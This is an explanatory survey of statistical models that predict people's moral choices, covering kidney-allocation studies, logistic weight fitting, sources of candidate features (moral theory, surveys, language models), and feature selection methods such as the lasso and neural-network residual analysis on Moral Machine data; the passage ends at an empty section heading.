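# Learning Moral Features and Their Weights from Data, and Whether the Weights Match Human Priorities

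## What a moral judgement model is

A moral judgement model is a statistical model that predicts people's moral verdicts, or their choices between two options, from a description of the case. Researchers have built such models for self-driving cars that cannot avoid a crash, charities deciding where to send surplus food, and hospitals with fewer kidneys than patients. The input is a short list of numbers, one for each feature of the case, such as a patient's age or the number of lives at stake. A fitting procedure uses a record of people's past choices to set a weight for each feature, which determines how far that feature moves the prediction. It is harder to determine whether the weights reflect what people care about than whether the model predicts well.

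### Two patients and one kidney

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave online volunteers a simple problem. Two fictional patients need a kidney transplant, but only one kidney is available. Participants were asked which patient should get it, not which patient they would give it to. In the first of the two studies, they knew only four things about each patient. The pair below is invented, but it uses those four features and only values that the study allowed.

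| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decades of life gained from the transplant | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Child dependents | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Past serious crimes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model represents Patient A only as the list (1, 2, 2, 0). Each feature had three possible values, so the study can describe 81 patients and 6,561 ordered pairs of patients. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a larger set of eight features, adding years on the waiting list, obesity, expected working hours after the operation and the chance that the body rejects the organ. Even eight features fall far short of a real case, and *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) points out that stylised dilemmas of this kind leave out clinical compatibility, logistics and regulation.

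The participant's answer also becomes a number, 1 for Patient A or 0 for Patient B, which machine-learning researchers call the label. The label doesn't record how sure the participant was or why they chose that patient. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, each session had 60 pairs, so a participant who completed all ten sessions produced 600 rows, each with two patients and one label, and the model learns from those rows alone.

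### From weights to a probability

The usual model for such data turns the differences between the two patients into a probability:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ w_j(a_j − b_j)))

Here a_j and b_j are Patient A's and Patient B's values on feature j, and w_j is the feature's weight. Σ means doing the multiplication for every feature and adding up the results. The rest of the formula, the logistic function, converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A total of zero gives a probability of one half, a large positive total gives nearly 1, and a large negative total gives nearly 0.

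The two patients in the table drank the same amount and neither has a criminal record, so those features don't affect the prediction, whatever their weights. The patients differ only in life gained and number of children. Suppose, for illustration, that one participant's weights are 0.9 for each decade of life gained and 0.7 for each child. Patient A loses 0.9 for gaining one decade less than Patient B and gains 1.4 for having two more children, for a total of 0.5. The probability that this participant chooses Patient A is then 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 0.62. If Patient B had one child, the total would fall to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45, so the model would predict that the participant chooses Patient B.

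Boerstler and colleagues write the same model in terms of the logarithm of the odds. If the chance of choosing A is 0.62, the odds are about 1.65 to 1, and the logarithm of 1.65 is 0.5, the total just computed. The model is also a version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one option over another depends on the ratio of their scores.

The same formula can describe one person's judgements or a group's. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) fitted it separately to each of 404 participants in a kidney study, giving each participant their own eight weights. For the Moral Machine, a very large online survey about self-driving cars, they pooled the answers within each country to get one set of weights per country.

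### Fitting the weights, and checking them

A fitting procedure estimates the weights, 0.9 and 0.7, from the participant's answers. It starts with a guess and calculates how probable those answers would be if the guess were right. With the weights above, the model gives a probability of 0.62 to choosing Patient A and 0.38 to choosing Patient B. For every pair in the record, the procedure takes the probability of the option the participant chose. It multiplies these probabilities together, then adjusts the weights until the product is as large as possible.

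Suppose the patients in a record always differ in their number of children, and the one with more children always wins. Increasing the weight on children would always make that record more probable, so the weight would grow without limit. To prevent this, Baharav and colleagues, like most people who fit these models, add a penalty for large weights, called regularisation. They first rescale each feature difference to a common spread, because otherwise the penalty would affect a feature measured in single drinks differently from one measured in decades.

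A high score on the choices a model learned from does not show that it can predict new ones. A program could store all 60 answers and score 100% on them, yet have no way to predict the choice for a sixty-first pair. This is an extreme case of overfitting, in which a model learns the accidents of one particular record along with any underlying pattern. The standard check is to keep some choices back during fitting and measure the share of those the model gets right, called held-out accuracy. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, did this with data from both studies by Boerstler and colleagues. They fitted models on 70% of each participant's choices, tested them on the other 30%, and repeated the split twenty times. The plain logistic model averaged 0.90 in the first study and 0.89 in the second. Random forests,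 which average many branching decision trees and can fit almost any pattern, averaged 0.86 and 0.85. Their lower accuracy could be due to overfitting or to the method being a poor fit for the data.

Even perfectly consistent answers don't fully determine a model's weights. Boerstler and colleagues applied a fixed rule (more dependents wins, with ties broken by less alcohol, then fewer crimes, then more life gained) without error to the pairs that the real participants had seen. They then fitted a separate logistic model to the answers from each session. In the first study's setting, two such models agreed on average on 90.3% of all possible pairs. Because the rule never changed, the remaining disagreement must come mostly from fitting each model to only a few dozen pairs.

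Keswani and colleagues repeated some pairs of patients within and between sessions and found that participants changed their answer about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. A model that uses only the patients' features can't predict both answers when a participant changes theirs, so it can't reach 100% accuracy. One type of model, fitted to each person separately, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group of participants than for the most consistent group.

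### The proposal of 2017

*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) sets out the plan behind much of this work. It sketches two general ways for an AI system to make moral decisions without new ad-hoc rules for every application. One extends game theory, and the other uses machine learning. In the machine-learning approach, the features come from moral philosophy and moral psychology, and the labels are human subjects' verdicts on a set of dilemmas. A standard learning algorithm uses these to train a classifier, a model that sorts actions into morally right and morally wrong. Conitzer and colleagues thought it important that people be able to read the classifier, because ethics involves explaining why an act is right as well as identifying the right act.

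*Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier program, GenEth, that also extracted moral principles from coded cases. It coded factors such as harm and benefit as whole numbers and searched for logical rules that fitted the cases. GenEth relied on ethicists, but the 2017 proposal made it possible to ask anyone, and so to collect far more data.

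For a kidney, the natural features include the chance of rejection and how urgently the patient needs the organ, but the paper expresses doubt that anyone could easily list all the relevant ones, even in so narrow a domain. It leaves open, for example, whether it is relevant that one patient has made a large donation to medical research and the other has not. Its larger aim is to find abstract features that apply across domains, and for these it points to existing lists, such as the five "moral foundations" of the psychologists Haidt and Joseph: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

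Conitzer and colleagues hoped that a machine trained on human verdicts could be morally better than the humans, which critics had said was impossible. They replied that pooling many people's views might cancel out individual mistakes, and that a learning algorithm might find general principles people had not been aware of, which could then improve human intuitions.

The doubt and the hope conflict more than is apparent from the paper. A model can only discover principles that its features can express. If donations to research are not on the list of features, the model can't give them a weight, however many choices it learns from. If donors also differ from other patients in a feature that is on the list, that feature's weight will reflect part of the effect of the donations. Such a model can reveal a surprising weight on a feature that somebody already thought to include, or a surprising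 combination of such features.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, applied a version of the plan to kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They collected people's choices between patients, estimated scores from those choices, and used the scores in the matching algorithm of a simulated exchange. They called the result a proof of concept and did not advocate using their weights in a real exchange, partly because their study had allowed only two values for age.

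### Why good prediction does not settle what people care about

Anyone who builds a moral judgement model has to choose its features and then estimate how much weight each one gets. Whether those weights match people's priorities is a separate question. It is hard to answer because the priorities people reveal in their choices, state when asked and would endorse on reflection can all differ. Accuracy on held-out data helps with choosing features and estimating weights, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the weights match people's priorities.

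One reason is that many pairs are easy. If Patient A gains more life, has more children and has no criminal record, almost any sensible set of weights favours Patient A. In their first study, Boerstler and colleagues found that logistic models fitted to two different participants agreed, on average, on 79.9% of all possible pairs. Models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on 84.8%, but each had much less data, so the gap probably understates how much people differ. A model could therefore be about 80% accurate and still have the wrong priorities, because the pairs on which different priorities lead to different choices may be a small part of the test.

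Another reason is that different ways of deciding can lead to nearly the same choices. Cousins and colleagues showed this with a simulated decision-maker whose rule they had written. It gave one point to the patient with more life to gain, one point to any patient with dependents and one point to any patient who had waited more than six years, then added random noise to the difference in points. A logistic model predicted its choices with an accuracy of 0.74, and a more flexible model that could learn thresholds reached 0.76. Despite their similar accuracy, the models represent the rule very differently. The logistic model has to give a second dependent as much weight as the first, although the true rule gives the second no weight.

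The same thing happened with a real participant, labelled P4. The flexible model had an accuracy of 0.78 and the logistic model 0.76, a gap smaller than the variation in either figure across test splits. Both models found that dependents and alcohol mattered most to P4 and that crimes hardly mattered. Only the flexible model found that life gained mattered just when the patient had no dependents, a pattern that a single weight for life gained cannot represent. In the example of the two patients, Patient B's two decades would count and Patient A's one decade would not. P4's actual rule is unknown, so the flexible model may also be wrong, but the pattern it found resembles what people say they do. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty people about kidney allocation. Half of them applied thresholds or some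 other nonlinear scale to a feature, and some ignored features altogether to make the choice manageable. The interviewers therefore distinguish between a model that reaches the same judgements as a person and one that reaches them by the same process. One interviewee said of AI systems: "what they might think should be ranked as priority, I may not".

A model can predict human judgements too closely. Conitzer and colleagues noted that people's answers can change with the wording of a dilemma, or even with the order in which dilemmas are presented. A model built to mirror human judgements would have to copy those shifts, and each one it copied would raise its accuracy, even though very few people would say that the order of the questions should help decide who gets a kidney.

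## Where candidate features come from

A selection algorithm can only keep or drop the features on its list, so whoever writes the list determines much of the model before anyone collects data. Researchers have taken their lists from moral theory, public surveys and, more recently, language models.

### Lists from moral theory

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross listed what he called prima facie duties: to keep promises, make up for wrongs one has done, show gratitude, act justly, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. A prima facie duty always counts in favour of an act, but a weightier duty can override it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend has a reason to go, but may have a stronger reason to stop for an injured stranger on the way. Features in a judgement model work similarly. Each one shifts the verdict in some direction, and the verdict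 depends on their combined effect. Ross did not give his duties numerical weights or a fixed ranking, and he did not claim that the list was complete.

Turning a duty into a model input is harder. When two patients need the same kidney, "act justly" might mean counting years on the waiting list, marking down a patient with a criminal record, or tossing a coin. Ross's list doesn't help a researcher choose among these codings, which would produce very different models.

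The philosopher Bernard Gert came closer to a usable list. His account of common morality has ten rules, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive", and a set of questions to ask about any act that breaks one. They include what harm the act causes or prevents, whether the person affected would want it, whether there is a better alternative, and whether it is an emergency. A researcher could code several of these as yes or no. But the questions are meant for acts that break a rule, and a surgeon who gives the kidney to Patient A doesn't necessarily break any rule towards Patient B. Most of the questions then have the same answer for both patients, so they can't affect the prediction.

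The 2017 proposal by Conitzer and colleagues pointed to moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people respond to when they make moral judgements. Two of its foundations, harm and purity, are now called care and sanctity. Psychologists dispute the number of foundations, and some argue that nearly all moral judgement comes down to perceived harm. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) places the evidence somewhere between a single dimension and several independent ones, since studies often find several dimensions that correlate with one another. A recent revision of the theory splits fairness into equality and proportionality. When two patients need the same kidney, equality may favour giving both the same chance, while proportionality may favour the one who drank less. A model with a single "fairness" feature could not distinguish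 the two.

### Asking people what ought to count

Candidate features can also come from asking people to list them. In the first stage of *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, 100 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read a short description of kidney waiting lists and imagined a country writing a new allocation policy. Each person then named four patient attributes that the policy morally ought to take into account and four that it morally ought not to.

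Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. The team discarded attributes that the existing American algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility. Of the remaining categories, it kept the eight that more people thought should count than thought should not.

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count | Share of mentions in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 | 89% |
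| Health, behavioural (diet, drug use) | 53 | 5 | 91% |
| Health, general (such as cancer prognosis) | 44 | 9 | 83% |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 | 78% |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 | 100% |

The numbers drop sharply after general health, so the researchers used only the first three categories in the next stage, where people chose between patients.

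The instructions had named age as an example of an attribute the policy might consider, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably led more people to list it. They chose age because it had come up often in informal trials and existing policy already used it to some extent, and they hoped the effect would be small. Finding out how many of the 80 would have thought of age unprompted would require a second group, given a different example or none.

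A more general problem is that the cut after the third category reflects how readily people think of an attribute more than how widely they accept it, because an open question measures both. Among participants who mentioned age, supporters outnumbered opponents by eight to one. The ratio was the same for expected future, which covers life expectancy and quality of life after surgery, and nobody objected to attitude. The researchers make a similar point about criminal record, which only nine participants thought of but 30 might have approved of if asked directly.

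The cut limits what a model can detect. Three of the four features in the later kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues (dependents, past crimes and life gained) belong to categories that fell below it. Dependents were one of the two features that mattered most to participant P4, which a model restricted to age, drinking and general health could not have shown.

Unlike choice data, surveys about what ought to count let people rule out a feature they consider morally irrelevant, however well it predicts choices. Most participants did not find race an acceptable basis for priority, so none of the patient descriptions in the next stage mentioned it. An algorithm that ranks features by informativeness would keep race if people's choices in the dataset varied with it, because race would improve the predictions. Even when people rule out a feature, though, a proxy for it could still carry some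 of the same information into the model.

The researchers also had to turn the survey's broad categories into specific values. They represented behavioural health as either one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and general health as either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. The model therefore left out smoking and diet, which some respondents may have meant by behavioural health. The researchers said that a real exchange would need doctors and other stakeholders to help set the weights, but they weren't sure of the right mix, since medical training doesn't seem especially useful for judging how much a patient's small children should matter.

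### Having a language model read the case

Kidney studies describe patients in a few standard fields, but most moral cases are told as stories, and someone has to turn the story into features before a small model can use it. *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (Kwon, Levine and Tenenbaum, 2023) uses a language model for this step. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) published a fuller account under the same main title.

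The MoralExceptQA test set has 148 scenarios in which someone may be breaking a rule. In one group, people cut in line. In another, children cannonball into a pool beside an art tent, where splashing could ruin the art. In the third, a stranger offers a man called Hank money to damage his neighbour's property, for example a thousand dollars to break all the windows. Many people judged each scenario, and the model has to predict the share who found the act acceptable.

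In the most automatic method, GPT-4 is given all the scenarios in a group and asked which pieces of information matter most for deciding whether the act is acceptable. For Hank, one answer was whether somebody had threatened his family. GPT-4 then picks a format for each feature (yes or no, a scale from −50 to 50, or an open-ended number) and fills in the values in a separate conversation for each scenario. It does all this without access to the human judgements. A linear regression then predicts those judgements from the values by adding up the features, each multiplied by a fitted weight.

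A second method keeps the regression but takes the features from earlier psychological studies, leaving GPT-4 only to fill in the values. A third passes those values to a model that psychologists had already built, where one existed. For Hank it is

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(offer − β × cost)))

Here the offer is what the stranger pays, and the cost is the amount needed to undo the damage. β is the ratio of offer to cost at which half of people accept the act, and γ sets how sharply opinion shifts around that point. If β were 2 and the damage cost $300, an offer of $600 would split people evenly. This is the same logistic formula as in the kidney example, with two features that a theorist picked.

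| Method | Accuracy | Average error in predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 asked directly | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 picks features and values, then regression | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| Features from psychology, GPT-4 values, then regression | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| Features from psychology, GPT-4 values, existing model | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| Features from psychology, human values, existing model | 88.1% | 0.08 |

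Kwon and colleagues reported in 2023 that the approach beat the previous best accuracy by 18 percentage points. The previous best, 66%, came from an older language model, and GPT-4 asked directly is as accurate as any of the hybrids. The hybrids are better than GPT-4 alone at predicting how divided people are. A model that predicts 95% acceptance when 55% of people accept an act gets the majority right but misses the share by 40 percentage points. Some of the hybrids' advantage may come from training rather than features, because the regressions were fitted to human judgements in this dataset and GPT-4 alone was not.

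Still, the first method lost only about one percentage point when GPT-4 chose the features. GPT-4's features overlapped considerably with those psychologists had used. Kwon and colleagues also checked whether the features affected GPT-4's own verdicts, by rewriting scenarios with different feature values and asking it to judge them again. Only human answers to the rewritten scenarios could show whether the features also affect people's judgement.

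The last row of the table shows that predictions improved when people supplied the feature values, even though GPT-4's values were often more accurate. In the Hank scenarios, people tended to overestimate repair costs, while GPT-4 came close to the true figures. The same thing happened in a second experiment by Kwon and colleagues, about whether a fisher may use a powerful new hook that would wipe out the fish if too many others used it as well. GPT-4 correctly calculated that nothing bad happens until the number of users crosses a threshold, but people's estimates of the outcome began to fall before that point. The psychologists' model had an average error of 0.06 with people's estimates and 0.13 with GPT-4's. To predict human judgement, a model apparently has to use the facts as people see them, and correct estimates can make its predictions worse.

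### Proposing features from human verdicts

In the work on broken rules, GPT-4 chose features without knowing how people had judged. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) collected people's judgments before choosing features. It used 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and joining an illegal protest. These actions break three of Gert's ten rules, so theory guided the choice of actions but not of features. The 101 participants each answered "blame", "neutral" or "support" for about 50 scenarios, giving roughly 17 answers per scenario.

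The COMETH system first groups scenarios by action, then sorts each group by how people judged the scenarios, ignoring the wording. Each new scenario joins the cluster whose split of blame, neutral and support is closest to its own, provided the difference is below a set threshold. Otherwise it starts a new cluster. When two clusters become similar enough, the system merges them. For example, a scenario in which a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn at night drew 59% support and 18% blame, and COMETH placed it in a cluster averaging 59% support and 8% blame.

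The method uses a language model only after the scenarios have been clustered. The model reads the clusters and proposes five short descriptions for each as candidate features, such as "armed attacker" or "late at night". It is instructed to avoid moral terms like "unfair" and to choose descriptions that fit several scenarios in one cluster but not those in the others. It then marks each description as present or absent in every scenario. Finally, a fitting procedure gives each feature a weight so that the marks predict a scenario's cluster, and the most common verdict in that cluster becomes the predicted verdict. For euthanasia, explicit consent was evidence that a scenario belonged to a cluster that people mostly supported.

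Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH roughly doubles agreement with the majority verdict, from about 30% for language models asked directly to about 60%. Their detailed results suggest a smaller gain, from about 44% to 59% when averaged over all models and prompts. One of the three language models often failed to answer in the required format, which makes its scores harder to interpret, but Qwen3-Next-80B always complied. Averaged over the prompts, Qwen3-Next-80B matched the majority in the following shares of scenarios.

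| Action | Asked directly | With COMETH |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Euthanasia | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Killing to protect | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Illegal protest | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Lying to support someone | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Lying out of self-interest | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| All six | 0.45 | 0.59 |

COMETH did much better than the language model on three actions and worse on the other three. The language model's score of 0.15 for euthanasia is below the one third that random guessing among three answers would give, so it must have consistently favored answers other than the majority's. COMETH had learned from people's verdicts, so it could have corrected this just by knowing the usual verdict on euthanasia, without using any features. The weights did contribute something, since agreement was typically two to three times lower when COMETH used feature frequencies alone.

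The quality of the features is harder to defend. One scenario in the stealing set reads, in full, "A father steals food to feed his starving children." The language model marked it as having eight of 25 features. "Food for family" and "urgent need" are reasonable, but the sentence doesn't mention four of the others: "fruit from stall", "snacks from cafeteria", "from warehouses" and "during disaster". Morlat and colleagues regard the markings as consistent with what a person would give, which is hard to accept for this example. If the father's theft counts as theft from a warehouse, the weight on "from warehouses" is a poor measure of how people judge such thefts.

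When fitting the weights, Morlat and colleagues held back two scenarios at a time for testing, but the language model seems to have proposed its features from complete clusters, including the test scenarios. If so, the features already contained some information about the answers. Features the researchers built into the scenarios by hand gave high agreement for euthanasia and illegal protest and lower agreement elsewhere, so neither source of features was reliably better.

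### What a representation allows a model to learn

Any list of features also determines which cases count as alike. If a model uses only age, drinking and health, it must make the same prediction for any two patients who match on all three. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied similarity between cases directly in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, using a learner that receives no features, only a table of how similar each action is to every other.

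Such a learner judges a new action by its similarity to actions it has already seen. In a simplified case from their analysis, it knows the scores y₁ and y₂ of two actions whose similarity to each other is r, and the new action has similarity s to each of them. Every action has similarity 1 to itself. The predicted score is then

s(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + r)

Suppose the known actions are two thefts, scored 30 and 20 points below neutral, with r = 0.25. If the learner's representation makes a new theft fairly similar to both, with s = 0.5, it predicts 20 points below neutral. If the representation puts the new theft far from both, with s = 0.1, it predicts only 4 points below. The feedback on the first two thefts is the same in both cases, so the representation alone explains why the second prediction is so close to neutral.

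To test this on real judgements, Wynn and colleagues took 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. One group of people rated how moral the actions were, and another rated how similar they were to each other. The researchers then built learners on similarity tables from 20 language models. Each learner trained on 25 actions, receiving scores based on the human morality ratings, and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. The closer a language model's similarities were to people's, the better its learner chose among the unseen actions, with a correlation of 0.63. When the comparison used only similarities between training actions and unseen actions, the correlation rose to 0.77, as the analysis had predicted.

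Two further tests make it less likely that learners did better with human-like similarities only because those similarities came from language models that were better overall. As the researchers mixed more of people's similarity ratings into a language model's table, the learner using that table improved. They also built a table that treated actions as similar if their descriptions had similar numbers of characters. A learner using this table made about 438 immoral choices per 1,000 on unseen actions, compared with about 18 for a learner using people's similarities. However, human-like similarities gave no advantage in predicting how difficult people would find an unseen action. All 50 actions came from a single category of one dataset, and the ratings came from English speakers in the United States.

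Candidate features can come from a language model's own representation rather than a list that someone wrote. At each layer, the model turns a text into long rows of numbers, called activations. Yu and colleagues searched the activations of 14 language models for the five moral foundations. For each foundation, they averaged the activations produced by about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and they could measure how far any new text lies along it.

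They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the seven models trained only to predict text, posts labelled with a foundation lay further along its direction than posts about ordinary social norms. This held for all five foundations, though in the weakest cases the directions told the two kinds of post apart only slightly better than chance. Adding a direction to a model's activations also shifted its answers on a moral foundations questionnaire, roughly in proportion to the amount added, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Later training to follow instructions made care stand out more in one Llama model and weakened all five foundations in one Qwen model, so language models from different developers may well propose different features for the same case.

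Yu and colleagues take their results as support for the view that morality has several irreducible dimensions. The separation is evidence against the idea that these models represent all moral content as a single scale of harm. It is much weaker evidence for five dimensions in particular, because the researchers supplied five sets of scenarios, and subtracting averages yields a direction for almost any two groups of texts that differ. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many small features without a list of concepts to look for. In one Llama model, care split into separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress, a distinction that a single "care" feature would hide. But the researchers chose these features for their closeness to the five directions, so they would have missed any moral consideration far from all five.

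## Selecting features by how well they predict

Once researchers have a list of candidate features, an algorithm can choose among them by checking how much each one improves predictions of people's judgements. The standard methods come from general statistics and need no moral theory. They differ in how they handle features that overlap or that matter only in combination, both of which are common in moral cases.

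### Scoring features one at a time

The simplest method scores each feature separately and keeps the highest scorers. A common score is mutual information, the amount by which knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the verdict. If people judge a share p of the cases wrong and the rest right, the uncertainty (or entropy) of the verdicts, in bits, is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when the verdicts split evenly and 0 when they are all the same. To find a feature's mutual information, sort the cases into groups by the feature's value, calculate the entropy within each group, and subtract the average from the overall entropy:

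I(feature; verdict) = H(all cases) − Σ (share of cases in group) × H(group)

Suppose people judge 1,000 cases in which one person harms another and call the act wrong in half of them, so the entropy of their judgments is 1 bit. In 500 cases the victim is a stranger, and people call 40% of those acts wrong. In the other 500 the victim is a friend, and they call 60% wrong. Each group has an entropy of 0.971 bits, so knowing whether the victim is a stranger or a friend reduces the entropy by about 0.029 bits.

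Scoring features one at a time misses those that predict only in combination. Suppose half of all patients want to hear their diagnosis, doctors reveal it half the time regardless of what the patient wants, and people judge a doctor wrong exactly when the doctor goes against the patient's wishes. Knowing only what the patient wanted leaves the verdict at 50–50, and so does knowing only what the doctor did. Each feature alone therefore has zero mutual information with the verdict, even though the two together determine it.

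Stepwise search scores features as a set. Forward selection starts with an empty model, tries each candidate in turn, keeps the one that helps most, and repeats until no addition helps enough. Backward elimination starts with every feature and repeatedly removes the least useful. With 30 candidates there are over a billion possible sets, but forward selection fits at most 465 models. However, it can miss the best set. In the diagnosis example, it would stop with an empty model because neither feature helps alone.

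A stepwise search also needs a rule for deciding whether a feature improves prediction enough to include. A common choice is the Akaike information criterion, AIC = 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of weights and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to people's actual answers. Lower is better, so an extra weight has to raise ln L by more than 1. This is a substantial requirement with 60 answers, but with 15 million, a feature can meet it by improving the average log-probability of an answer by one ten-millionth, which is negligible.

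### The lasso and correlated features

The lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, selects features and fits their weights at the same time. It chooses the weights that minimise

−ln L(w) + λ Σ |w_j|

The second term is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. In a linear regression with uncorrelated features on a common scale, this penalty moves each weight towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.2, weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 become 0.7, 0.5 and exactly 0, so the third feature drops out. Ridge regression, which penalises squared weights instead, would shrink all three by the same proportion and drop none. As *Structural randomised selection* (2022) notes, researchers usually set λ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that predicts held-out data best.

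When two features are highly correlated, small differences between samples can determine which one the lasso selects. Suppose younger patients in a hospital's records nearly always gain more years of life from a transplant, so that youth and life gained have a correlation of 0.95. In one sample, people's ratings of who deserves priority have a correlation of 0.50 with life gained and 0.48 with youth. For a linear regression with λ = 0.2, the lasso gives life gained a weight of 0.30 and youth a weight of zero, because adding youth to the model improves its predictions too little to outweigh the penalty. If the two correlations with the ratings are swapped in the next sample, youth gets a weight of 0.30 and life gained gets zero.

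*Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) calls the lasso's choice among such features fairly arbitrary and warns that small changes in the data can alter it. *Random lasso* (2011) likewise says that independent samples from one population should be expected to yield different selections. This hardly affects prediction, since either feature predicts nearly as well as the other. But a reader would conclude from the first model that people want kidneys to go where they do most good, and from the second that people favour the young.

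The elastic net adds a penalty on squared weights to the lasso's penalty, so it tends to keep or drop correlated features together. Ridge regression, which uses only the squared penalty, would give the two features in the first sample weights of 0.27 and 0.19 if the penalty were 0.1 times each squared weight. The squared penalty makes the weights more stable but introduces its own bias. *Random lasso* points out that the elastic net performs poorly when correlated features have very different effects, especially opposite ones. If older patients have usually waited longer, and people count age against a patient but waiting time in their favour, the penalty pulls the two weights together when they should be far apart.

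### Using a neural network to find what is missing

All these methods choose features from an existing list. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, proposed a way to find features missing from the list. They used about 12.5 million answers to Moral Machine dilemmas in which an empty self-driving car must kill one of two groups of pedestrians.

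They began with a simple model and a neural network. The simple model gave each type of character a value and added up the values on each side, with a penalty if saving that side meant swerving and another if its pedestrians were crossing illegally. A logistic function turned the difference between the sides into a probability. The network received the same information, encoded as 42 numbers, and could combine them in almost any way. On held-out dilemmas, the simple model was 76.3% accurate and the network 77.4%. The network was more accurate only with more than about 100,000 answers, so a laboratory study would not have revealed the difference.

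Next, the researchers looked for dilemmas in which the network predicted better than the simple model. In one, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and swerving would kill a cat crossing legally. About 78% of people saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the simple model predicted only 41%, because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. Other dilemmas that the simple model predicted badly also set a lone human against a lone pet, so the researchers named the missing feature "humans versus animals". A second cluster of errors suggested another feature, "old versus young".

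Both features were among six problem types that the Moral Machine's designers had used to generate dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues added all six, and accuracy rose to 77.1%. They infer that participants constructed the types themselves, since the website never revealed them. That may be right for the two types found through the errors. The other four came from the designers' list, and the only evidence for them is that accuracy improved when all six were added together.

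*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), which a journal published in 2020, extended the work to 15.2 million answers and explained why the simple model should be compared with the network instead of with people's answers. Let y be an answer, f the true tendency to choose one side, g the simple model's prediction, and σ² the variance of the noise in the answers. Then

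E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

Only the first term on the right is the simple model's fault. In a very large dataset, the dilemmas with the biggest gaps between y and g will mostly be those with the most noise. Replacing y with the network's prediction f̂ removes the noise and puts the network's own error in its place:

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²]

The network is the better guide when the last two terms add up to less than σ². This should eventually happen, because more data reduces the network's error but not the noise. Nobody can observe f, so the researchers assumed this condition held once the network predicted better than the simple model. They called the method scientific regret minimization because it counts only avoidable errors against the simple model.

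The largest gap between the simple model's predictions and people's answers shows why this helps. A car is heading for four humans, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill the humans. In 44 closely similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did. The simple model predicted 12% and the network 17%. Agrawal and colleagues call the data point noisy, but ordinary chance can't produce it: with 649 independent answers and a true rate of 17%, it lies more than fifty standard errors away. A fault in the records or one visitor answering repeatedly seems more likely. Either way, a researcher who tried to explain it would have added an unnecessary feature.

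The team went round the loop four times.

| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Character values and two penalties | 75.6% |
| Six problem types added | 76.0% |
| More contrasts added, such as doctors versus other humans | 76.4% |
| Two-way combinations added | 76.4% |
| Three-way combinations added | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The gains closed the gap with the network, though they look small. For comparison, the researchers also tried what amounts to backward elimination. They started with 1,562 features (the basic ones and their two- and three-way combinations) and repeatedly removed every feature whose weight might plausibly be zero. This left 181 features and an accuracy of 75.8%, lower than that of the simple model with six named additions. Elimination could not have found "humans versus animals", because expressing that contrast through the basic features would take combinations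 of about twenty.

Agrawal and colleagues describe their final model as entirely interpretable, since each of its 200 or so weights belongs to a named feature, but a weight can mislead when read alone. The model's preference for humans is in a separate weight for "humans versus animals", which is 1.034, and its values for a man and a dog are nearly equal, at 0.339 and 0.333. The model from backward elimination lacks that feature and gives a man 0.692 and a dog 0.152. Both models learned from the same public dataset, and most of the difference comes from which features each one includes.

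### Testing the new features on new people

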